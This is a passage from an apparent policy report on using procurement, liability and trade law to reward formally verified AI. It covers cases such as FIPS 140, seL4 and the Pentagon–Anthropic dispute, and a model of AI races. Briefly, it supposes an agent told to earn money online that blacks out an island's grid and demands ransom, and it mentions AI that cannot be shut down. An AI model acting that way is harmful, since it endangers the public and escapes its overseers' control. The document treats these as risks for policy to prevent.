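In 1987 the government adopted a less demanding requirement under the slogan "C2 by '92", which was that agencies handling national security information would have to use systems of at least class C2. This worked because manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated, and a government customer could hardly buy one that hadn't been. Completed evaluations rose from three in 1989 to 17 in 1994, nearly all of them in the lower classes.

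The Orange Book also tied proof to features that few customers wanted. A product could earn an A1 rating only if it enforced military-style labels, so a simple device with an excellent proof but no labels didn't qualify. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering data than from reading it. Even the military had trouble, since an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory showed that a message system built on the standard model was almost unusable. European governments later graded features and assurance separately. Purchasing rules that prefer verified AI should do the same, so that suppliers get credit for proving the property the buyer needs.

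Manufacturers also complained that evaluators changed the rules during evaluations. They had expected modest paperwork for the lower rating classes, but evaluators insisted on detailed design documents of little use to the developers. One IBM product was rated only C1 after the government had used it as an example of C2. In that case the written rule was clear, and IBM's engineers had left out a required control because they thought it would slow the system too much.

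Lipner credits the Orange Book with making manufacturers more aware of security, and most of them adopted the features of class C2. It's unclear whether they would have done so anyway. In the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. His overall verdict is negative, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. Lipner canceled the VAX kernel, so he isn't a neutral judge, but SCOMP's sales support his conclusion.

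### FIPS 140

FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect keys), has had much more influence on ordinary products. The first version appeared in 1994 and the current one in 2019. Private laboratories test each module. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner then review the results and issue a certificate.

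Federal agencies must use a validated module whenever they protect sensitive information with cryptography. Since 2002, agency heads have had no legal power to waive this requirement. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, so being nearly compliant doesn't help a supplier.

Manufacturers have obtained thousands of certificates, and consumer products such as Windows computers and iPhones contain validated modules. The standard succeeded partly because it requires so little. A module is a small component a company can build once and use in everything it sells, and private customers don't notice it, whereas the A1 requirements meant changing the whole operating system.

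Early in the program, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the first 164 modules. But a certificate is weak evidence that a module is secure. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used library, discovered that one random number generator in their validated module had never worked, although it had passed the tests. Apparently nobody had tried to use it. In 2017 researchers found that a common family of security chips generated weak keys, and some products containing those chips had certificates.

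FIPS 140 gives a supplier little reward for proving its code correct. Amazon has proved parts of its validated cryptographic library, but a federal buyer would have had to accept the library without those proofs. The standard also discourages repairs, because a changed module is no longer the one the laboratory tested, and a new review can take more than a year. An AI rule modeled on FIPS 140 would probably cover a great many products but require only tests and paperwork.

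### Research funding

The most impressive verified systems came from publicly funded research, not from purchasing rules. In DARPA's HACMS program, which ran from 2012 to 2017, engineers began with a small commercial quadcopter that a red team could easily take over. They rebuilt its software with verified components, and the red team then failed to break in, even with the source code.

The engineers then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They ran the seL4 microkernel on one of its computers to isolate the programs from one another, and left much of the other software unverified. The red team received full control of the part that handled the camera and could crash it, but couldn't get out of it or interfere with the flight. Boeing's own engineers did much of this work, which suggests that a manufacturer can add verified separation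 to an existing product without employing many proof specialists.

A research center funded by the Australian government provided most of the early money for the seL4 kernel. The team finished its main proof in 2009, and the kernel's owners released the code publicly in 2014. The Chinese carmaker NIO has since built seL4 into its vehicles' operating system. Once someone has paid for the proof, any company can use it, including competitors of firms in the country that funded it.

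Research funding avoids the problem that stopped Digital, because researchers don't have to recover their costs from sales. But it doesn't oblige anyone to use the result. The Little Bird was a demonstration, and no rule required the armed services to buy aircraft built the same way. DARPA has since paid for further programs to bring formal methods into military suppliers' ordinary work, which suggests that the suppliers hadn't adopted them on their own. A government could combine funding with purchasing by paying researchers to build, prove and publish a monitor, then requiring that monitor or an equivalent in the systems it buys.

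### AI purchasing rules in December 2026

Two White House memoranda from April 2025 set the general rules for federal agencies. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) describes that memo's main provisions as a preference for American AI, risk management, and protection against systems that don't work with other suppliers' products.

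The companion memorandum covers "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect people's safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test these systems before deployment and assess their impact, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. If a system falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must either stop using it or grant a waiver and publish the reasons, according to the National Law Review.

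The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for other agencies, added detailed terms on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to design and train their language models to answer factual questions accurately. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend a model at any time. Suppliers must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails or degrades its performance.

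The terms apply when an agency buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that they override the supplier's own terms of service. They also cover subcontractors that develop or operate such a model as part of the product. A rule on verification would need similar powers to test products and demand notice of changes, so GSA has already drafted part of what such a rule would need. But the current terms would treat a supplier that could prove something about its product the same as one that had made reasonable efforts.

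In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the Defense Department's own standard contract language, which it sent to its buyers on 20 October 2026 to carry out the order. Suppliers have to document their compliance as a formal part of each proposal. The contract language came 15 months after the order, so a government that cares about a property of AI systems can require it in contracts fairly quickly. GSA, working under the same order, dropped most of the language about bias after companies objected to it.

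A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, requires AI in military and intelligence systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, with rigorous testing throughout, according to a summary by the reseller Carahsoft. This is the federal rule closest to what supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want. A proof could help a supplier show that its system is controllable, but there is no evidence that having one would raise the supplier's score.

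California requires companies that want state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Once the state designates its independent verification organizations, probably from 2028, it could also favor products that one of them has assessed.

The EU has published model contract terms that follow the duties in the AI Act, which public buyers can use for high-risk AI. Canada requires federal departments to score the likely impact of an automated decision system, and systems with higher scores need outside review and more human involvement. None of these American, European or Canadian rules appears to give a bidder credit for formal verification. Officials could accept a proof as supporting evidence under several of them, but a supplier that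 spent $30 million on a proof would have no reason to expect more sales.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department used its purchasing power against Anthropic, a supplier that wanted to limit how its customers used AI. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

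The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this ruling restricts both the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

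According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with the company or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it. A preference for verified systems would be safe under this ruling as long as it affected only the government's own purchases.

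The dispute also raises the question of who writes the specification. Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, but a verified monitor could enforce a similar limit in software, for example by preventing a drone from firing until a named officer had approved the target. A department that insists on being free to use a system for any lawful purpose would probably regard such a monitor as a defect unless it had chosen the limit itself.

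NSPM-11 makes this more likely. Agencies must ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). They must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A supplier could still sell the military a monitor with a fixed limit that officers had written, but couldn't keep the power to tighten that limit later.

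### The government's share of the market

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the government's share of AI spending, but figures for information technology (IT) give a rough idea. The US federal government spends a little over $100 billion a year on IT. The research firm Gartner forecast worldwide IT spending of about $6 trillion for 2026, so the federal share is a little under 2%. US state and local governments spend at least as much again, which brings the US government share to roughly 4%.

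Anthropic's contract suggests a similar share for advanced models. In February 2026, as the dispute came to a head, the company reported revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year. The whole $200 million would have been 1.4% of that, even if the department had spent it in a single year. The contract's small size helps explain why Anthropic could refuse, though it could have lost far more revenue if it had also lost every customer that works for the Pentagon.

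If the federal government accounts for 2% of sales, the supplier that needs $150 million of government sales to pay for verification would need $7.5 billion in total sales, which few products reach. A preference in ordinary federal contracts would therefore have little effect on general AI models, and a developer might stop bidding before it changed how it built them.

The government is a far more important customer for some other products. If public bodies buy 60% of a product, total sales of $250 million are enough. Only governments buy air traffic control systems and weapons in large numbers, and public bodies run most metros and many water systems. Engineers can also write specifications in these areas. But a single town's water utility buys very little, so utilities would need to adopt a common specification and buy together. RATP had an advantage because it was one large operator that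 knew exactly what it needed, and because other cities needed nearly the same thing.

A government can increase its influence by extending the rule to its contractors. If every company working on a Pentagon contract had to use a verified sandbox for its AI agents, many would probably use it for their other work too, because running two systems is inconvenient. This would favor a small component that fits into many products, as FIPS 140 did.

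### Waivers, elections and trade rules

An agency that needs a system urgently will ask for a waiver, and suppliers notice when agencies get them. Waivers weaken a minimum requirement the most, because every purchase needs one until a product qualifies. A government could start with a price preference for verified systems and announce a date for the minimum requirement, which would take effect only once at least two suppliers had qualified. Each waiver could then specify the missing product and expire after a year, which would give companies a public list of what to build.

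Presidents can replace purchasing policies much faster than companies can verify products. The Biden administration issued its memorandum on buying AI in the fall of 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it the following April. NSPM-11 likewise replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. GSA's new terms are also easy to withdraw, since they remain a temporary departure from its regulations until the agency completes a formal rule. Digital, by contrast, worked on its kernel for nine years. A company won't start even a three-year project for a preference that might disappear after six months.

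Purchasing rules last longer when they are written into law, as the ban on waiving FIPS 140 has. A signed contract protects the supplier even more, because a later government that cancels it usually has to pay. This is a reason to commit in advance to buying systems that take years to develop, provided the commitment specifies the property to be proved and leaves the choice of technology open. A firm order for the VAX kernel would have saved Digital's project but left the government with shared computers that its staff no longer wanted.

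Trade rules are a smaller obstacle. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement binds the United States, the EU, Japan and others, but not China. For the contracts it covers, a member can't discriminate against suppliers from other members, and technical requirements should describe performance where appropriate and follow international standards where they exist. A preference for verified systems is compatible with these rules if a Japanese company can qualify for it on the same terms as an American one.

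The agreement would cause more trouble for a rule that reserved contracts for verified American systems. The United States negotiated an exception for contracts it sets aside for small businesses, but not one for verified products. An agency also couldn't accept only proofs in Lean, because the agreement requires buyers who name a particular product to accept equivalents. Officials would then have to decide whether another proof checker was equally trustworthy, and few purchasing departments employ anyone who could.

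## Competing with foreign suppliers in the home market

A purchasing preference affects only what the government buys. Everyone else can choose the cheapest or most capable product, which may come from a developer in a country without licensing or strict liability.

### When a company chooses the verified product

A company gains from verifying if

L + S > C + R,

where L is the damages it avoids, S is the extra profit from customers and markets that favor verified products, C is the extra cost of verification, and R is the revenue it loses because the verified product does less or comes out later.

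In the base example, where the reward for verification is a return to negligence, L is 50, C is 30 and R is zero. Suppose instead that customers dislike the restrictions that made the proof possible, as warehouse owners dislike fences, and the verified product brings in $25 million less.

| $ million a year | Safety work | Expected damages | Lost revenue | Purchasing preference | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
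| Home company, unverified | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Home company, verified | 40 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 |
| Home company, verified, with a preference | 40 | 0 | 25 | −15 | 50 |
| Foreign rival outside the law's reach, unverified | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without a preference, the company stays unverified because doing so costs $60 million a year, while the verified product costs $65 million. A purchasing preference worth $15 million a year reduces the cost of the verified product to $50 million, so the company verifies.

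The foreign rival still has a $40 million advantage. If each company sells $400 million a year in the home market, the rival can charge 10% less and make the same profit. If half the verified company's customers switch and expected harm is proportional to sales, the country's expected harm is $27.5 million a year. That is more than the $5 million expected if no one switched, but less than the $50 million expected without the rule. If the rival's annual chance of the accident is 2% instead of 1%, expected harm rises to $52.5 million, slightly more than without the rule.

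Victims can change the rival's behavior by collecting compensation for only part of the harm. If they can collect for a share r of it, an unverified product costs the rival 10 + 50r. If the rival has the same costs as the home company and can qualify for the same relief and preference, it verifies only if r is above 80%.

### Finding somebody at home to sue

Suppose the robot that broke the warehouse worker's leg came from a manufacturer outside the EU. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), she could sue the manufacturer and also the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is no importer or representative, she could sue the company that stored and shipped the robot. A distributor becomes liable if it can't tell her within a month who supplied the product or whom in the EU she can sue. The stated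 purpose of these rules is to give injured people an "enforceable claim".

The importer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but no contract between them can reduce what the importer owes the worker. A prudent importer will therefore ask for evidence that the robot is safe, or for a price low enough to cover the risk. The rule has this effect only if the importer has something to lose. In the base example, a 1% annual chance of bankrupting an importer with $100 million of assets adds $1 million a year to the expected cost of selling the product. That raises the rival's total cost from $10 million to $11 million, far short of the $50 million needed. Importers would have to carry insurance for the rule to affect large risks.

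The ARCH Act, the model state bill on catastrophic harm, would favor foreign developers that have no American assets. Under the draft by Tsalidis, a foreign developer would be liable but its distributors and resellers would not, so victims could win in court and have no one in the United States to collect from. A home developer would pay in full for the same accident. The drafters wanted to protect small businesses that can't test the models they use. They could keep that protection and still make distributors liable for foreign models whose developers have provided no financial guarantee.

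Remote services are harder still. The EU directive covers software that people use over the internet, but when a customer opens an account on a foreign developer's website, there is no separate importer or shipping company involved. That leaves the developer's authorized representative as the party in the EU to hold liable. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk already apply to providers outside the EU, and those providers generally have to appoint a representative there. But the representative may be a small office with few assets, and a developer that ignores the AI Act won't appoint one.

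### Collecting from a company abroad

A victim who wins against a foreign developer has to collect the damages wherever the developer has assets. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce an American award of damages, for example, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce punitive damages. Courts in the victim's own country can seize local bank accounts, equipment, patents and payments that local customers owe, but a developer that sells remotely may have nothing there except those payments.

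Threatening a foreign supplier with the loss of the home market can work better than a damages judgment alone. After the hurricanes of 2005, American builders imported Chinese drywall, some of which gave off gases that corroded the wiring in homes. Seven Virginia families won $2.6 million from the manufacturer Taishan, which didn't pay. In 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans held Taishan in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it came back to court. Taishan paid the families the following year, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million to other homeowners. The case took about ten years, and the threat worked because Taishan's corporate group wanted access to American customers.

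A government can avoid the delay by requiring financial security in advance. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, large ships must have proof that somebody can pay for a spill before they can use American ports, wherever their owners are based, and victims can claim directly from the guarantor. A legislature could require the same proof from any company that sells autonomous systems, domestic or foreign. The guarantor would then have a reason to find out which systems were safe.

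Governments can also make market access conditional on inspection. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets raises the same problem as collecting damages, but a company shut out of the market loses its European sales at once.

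Governments usually enforce bans on foreign suppliers through domestic companies. The American law against TikTok threatened app stores and hosting providers with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept supporting the app under its Chinese owner. The government could penalize these companies directly, though President Trump delayed enforcement for about a year while he sought a deal.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the company's models and run them on their own computers.

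### Models with no importer

A published model can enter a country without anyone selling it there. CEPS estimated in June 2026 that open models were about six months behind the most capable proprietary ones. A customer who won't pay for a verified product can therefore get a free one roughly as capable as the best model of six months earlier.

It's unclear whether the EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. But a manufacturer that builds a free model into a robot is liable for the model's defects, even if the model's developer isn't. A company that builds such a system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. These rules put the cost of defects on a manufacturer with assets in the EU, which can choose a safer component.

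A company that runs the downloaded model without building anything around it probably falls outside the directive, so a stranger it harmed would generally have to prove negligence. Rules on use are more reliable here. If a rule requires a verified monitor on a power grid, the monitor checks every command, whichever AI sent it.

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act can also shift responsibility to the company that brings a model into the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer that supplies a model to a company abroad is generally its provider, even if that company sells the resulting system in Europe. But if the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the other company becomes the provider. Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that this may let developers release models region by region to avoid the cost of compliance.

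Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does not license the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models. An American company could build on Llama 4 and sell the result in Paris, while a Parisian competitor had no license to use the same model. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. If that was the real reason, the law put European developers at a disadvantage without keeping the model from European customers.

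### The Brussels effect

A strict rule at home does less damage to home companies if their foreign competitors adopt it everywhere. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls this the Brussels effect. Multinational companies change their products to meet EU rules, then sell the same products worldwide because one version is cheaper than two. She gives five conditions:

- **Market size.** The market must matter to the exporter. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so EU rules on recyclable parts hardly affected them, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted.
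- **Regulatory capacity.** Officials need the expertise to write rules and the power to exclude companies that break them.
- **A preference for strict rules.** The strictest large market sets the standard, so a country with laxer rules than its trading partners has no effect.
- **Inelastic targets.** Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave for a country with easier rules.
- **Non-divisibility.** Making separate versions must be illegal, impractical or too expensive. Dow Chemical made all its products comply with EU chemicals law, but film distributors divided the world into regions and sold different DVDs in each.

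In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these conditions to the proposed AI Act. They predicted that companies would sell some EU-compliant systems elsewhere, particularly medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. They expected this where a separate version would require changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two products ("early forking"). They thought it less likely for products with more regional markets, such as credit scoring.

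The EU market does seem large enough. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation, mostly data protection law, appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The UK has broadly similar data protection law, and GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any public releases in either place.

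A GovAI study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, which casts some doubt on Meta's explanation for Llama 4. But the study ends before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it is poor evidence about what stricter requirements would do.

A company can also withhold one feature and keep the rest of its European business. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that European iPhones and iPads would not get its new assistant, although European Macs would. It attributed the decision to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open its devices to rival assistants. Apple had proposed an intermediary for Europe, phased in over 18 months, to control what those assistants could do with users' data, but the Commission refused. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in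 Europe* (2026) reports the Commission's claim that Apple asked for an exemption instead of developing a compliant product.

Bradford assumed that companies would rarely give up the whole EU market, and Apple didn't have to, since it could still sell phones there. Europeans got a different product from the rest of the world.

The EU's capacity and its preference for strict rules look weaker than they did in 2014. It got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after a three-month delay (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). However, Uuk told Jahangir that the Commission sent developers formal questions about their safety practices within about three weeks of getting its new powers. But the Commission has also withdrawn its AI liability proposal, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Bradford expected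 the main limits on the EU's influence to come from inside the EU.

Non-divisibility is the condition that verified AI is least likely to meet, because a developer can switch off a verified monitor for customers elsewhere. Suppose the company in the example sells three times as much abroad as at home, so that using the monitor everywhere would lose it another $75 million a year in revenue. If a second version without the monitor costs $5 million a year to maintain, the company will sell that version abroad. If the monitor blocked nothing that customers wanted, the company would leave it on everywhere, because it has already paid for the proof. Verification can therefore spread abroad even when it is expensive, but probably not when it makes the product less useful.

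There is some evidence that the AI Act has influence outside Europe. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But a company may mention the Act only because it has to obey it in Europe, and the article acknowledges that some American firms have responded to EU laws by changing only their European services. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also expects the Act's influence to be limited. A country with a smaller market than the EU's should expect its own rules to have less influence abroad.

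### Moving, restructuring and relabeling

A company can avoid a country's rules on training AI by training it abroad, but the country's rules on sale and use still apply there. A grid company on an island needs the island's license wherever its AI comes from. Bradford notes that few businesses have moved to countries with lax pollution laws. Moving is more attractive to AI developers than to steelmakers because developers can serve customers from almost anywhere, but they also need chips, electricity and specialists.

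A country that adopted a costly safety rule could also expect other governments to court its developers. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, although that dispute wasn't about a safety rule.

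A developer trying to avoid liability would find it cheaper to restructure than to move. The ARCH Act addresses the simplest form of restructuring by covering parent companies and affiliates that manage the developer's work from day to day. But the bill's compute threshold applies to the developer, so it might not cover a company that bought a finished model from an unrelated firm. The seller would remain liable, but it could pay out the proceeds to its shareholders and close. A legislature could prevent this by making liability pass to whoever acquires control of the model.

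Relabeling may be the cheapest option. Suppose the company in the example spends $2 million a year on lawyers and a new interface so that it can call its agent a "single-task tool" or "human-supervised". If courts accept the label, the negligence standard applies again and the company pays $12 million in total. If courts reject the label with probability p, the company's expected cost is 12 + 50p million dollars. Verification costs $50 million with the purchasing preference, so relabeling is cheaper if courts would reject the label less than 76% of the time.

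Some developers may already choose their terms with exemptions in mind. Simon Willison, a software developer, finds it credible that Meta calls its Llama models "open source" partly because the AI Act has special exemptions for open-source models.

A rule can discourage relabeling if it is based on what the product can do. If a company sells a general model as a tool for planning warehouse routes, an inspector can ask the model to write an email or find a flaw in a program. Renaming a general model shouldn't qualify it for the ARCH Act's single-task exemption, since the developer must also have designed it for that task. The simulator test for grid operators could expose false claims of human supervision. Companies may not be able to avoid the rules by keeping a model off the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns them that the AI Act may cover models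 they never release publicly.

### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a country to set safety requirements if it treats foreign suppliers no worse than comparable domestic ones and doesn't restrict trade more than it needs to. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos after Canada challenged it, and accepted that a health risk can mean two products aren't comparable. A government could similarly argue that unverified grid controllers aren't comparable to verified ones, provided the verification measures a real difference in risk.

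Rules for remote services depend more on what each country has promised. Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling, and the Appellate Body found in 2005 that the United States had promised to open that market. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting public morals could justify restrictions, but found that the United States hadn't shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A verification rule would have the same weakness if it exempted domestic developers or if foreign companies couldn't get an appointment with an approved verifier. Importer liability applies only to foreign products, but a country could defend it as giving victims the same remedy they would have against a domestic manufacturer.

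The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally prohibits a government from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale, but it lets regulators and courts require the code for a specific inspection or case. Requiring every license applicant to hand over its code might therefore violate the agreement, so a regulator might prefer proofs about the compiled program.

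The WTO's enforcement is weak because its Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, and a country that loses a case can usually block the ruling by appealing. Retaliation outside the WTO is a more immediate risk. The Brussels Times notes that the White House has presented AI regulation as a threat to American technological leadership. A smaller country that excluded American models might face tariffs whether or not its rule complied with trade law.

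### Whether a reputation for safety wins exports

Some advocates of strict rules expect the rules to help domestic companies sell abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers elsewhere may treat EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy. In the example, the company that gets no purchasing preference would need only slightly more than $5 million a year in extra export profit to make verification worthwhile.

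Foreign buyers are most likely to pay extra for a verified system when they would bear much of the harm from a failure and can check the evidence themselves. A foreign grid company loses money and customers in a blackout, and it can rerun a machine-checked proof with the equations for its own network, without trusting the seller's regulator. The metro suppliers' sales to other cities after the Paris order fit this pattern. A buyer has much less reason to pay extra when strangers would suffer most of the harm, unless its own country makes it liable too.

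In the 1990s, the economist Michael Porter made a similar argument about environmental rules. He suggested that well-designed rules could lead companies to innovations that more than covered the cost of compliance. Later studies have found better evidence that such rules lead to innovation than that companies profit from it. The analogy with verification also depends on how thoroughly certified products are checked, because one serious accident involving a weakly checked product could damage the reputation of every company that holds the same certificate.

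Exporters might also help the rule spread. Bradford observes that companies that have adjusted to EU standards often lobby their own governments to adopt them, so that purely domestic competitors face the same costs. A foreign manufacturer that had verified its grid controllers for an export market would have a similar reason to want its own government to require verification. A government could make its rule easier to adopt abroad by publishing its specifications and proof tools, though this would also help foreign competitors catch up with its own companies sooner.

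## Dangerous systems built and used abroad

A government can pressure a foreign company that sells robots in its country by threatening to bar it from the market. A company that builds and uses a general AI agent abroad may need nothing from that country, but the agent can still do damage there.

Suppose such a company tells its agent to earn money online. The agent finds a flaw in software that the island's power company uses, blacks out half the island and demands a ransom. The island's laws gave the agent's owner no reason to be careful. The owner needed no license because it never meant to run a grid, it sells nothing to the island's government, and it has no assets there for a court to seize. The island's liability law therefore had no effect on its choice between testing the agent for $10 million and verifying it for $40 million.

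Suppose also that systems at home cause $50 million of expected harm a year and agents abroad cause another $100 million. If the rules lead every home company to verify, the total falls from $150 million to $105 million. That may be a good result for domestic legislation, but most of the expected harm remains. The remaining share could be even larger for the worst outcomes, because an engineered virus or an AI that nobody can shut down would harm people in every country, wherever it came from.

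Aguirre accepts much of this argument. He thinks individual countries can manage many AI systems, but that bans on development are mostly an international matter because developers can usually escape a local ban by moving. In his plan, at least China and the United States would each decide not to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They would then need an agreement strong enough to assure each that the other was complying. He also thinks AI's dependence on computing hardware allows "something of a hybrid" between local and international control. But the company that attacked the island never had to move, so a rule that stopped developers from leaving the home country would not have affected it.

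### When only the leader has to be careful

Domestic rules might even increase the danger from abroad if they slow a careful developer at home and let a careless one elsewhere finish first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control such a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is difficult to do beyond its borders.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival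 succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains from competing only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses safety no higher than Δ/e.

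If the teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, the chance falls to 50% if neither knows any capability, including its own.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a safety rule that binds only one team, but their assumptions are enough to work out its effects. When two teams have known capabilities and an enmity of 1, and a tie counts as a win for the leader, each team's payoff is its own safety level if it wins and zero otherwise.

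1. Without a rule, the leader chooses s = Δ. At any higher level, the follower could win and still take some precautions. At Δ, the follower can't win even with none. This agrees with the paper's Δ/e.
2. Suppose a law requires the leader to keep its safety at or above a floor f. If its lead is at least f, it already meets the floor and nothing changes.
3. If its lead is smaller than f, the leader can't go low enough to hold off the follower. Assuming the leader stays at the floor, the follower wins with safety just under f − Δ.

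The table shows the winner and its safety for a floor of 0.8.

| Lead | No floor | Floor on the leader only | Floor on the follower, or on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Leader, 0.9 | Leader, 0.9 | Leader, 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Leader, 0.5 | Follower, 0.3 | Leader, 1.0 |
| 0.1 | Leader, 0.1 | Follower, 0.7 | Leader, 0.9 |

A floor on the leader alone makes the winner less safe if the lead is between half the floor and the floor (here, between 0.4 and 0.8). At a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%. In a close race, the same floor makes the winner much safer, because the follower no longer has to drop nearly every precaution to win. At a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 30%.

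Averaged over all leads in the 67% case, the floor on the leader reduces the chance of disaster to about 50%, but the leader then loses 96% of races. A government that considered a rival's success no better than a disaster would never adopt such a rule, even where it made the world safer.

A floor on the follower works much better. The leader can then raise its own safety to f + Δ, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. The average chance of disaster falls to about 4%, and adding a floor on the leader changes nothing. In this model, the country that is behind can do more for safety with its rules than the country that is ahead.

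The model has only one race, one winner and one kind of disaster, so it doesn't count the ordinary accidents that domestic rules prevent. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by a full unit, although some proofs are becoming easy to produce. In the model, the leader can't respond to a rule by investing more, and the follower can't copy the leader's safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity. For domestic law, the most important omission is the difference between building a system and using it. A license to run a grid restricts where people use an AI and needn't slow its developer's research.

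### What later models add

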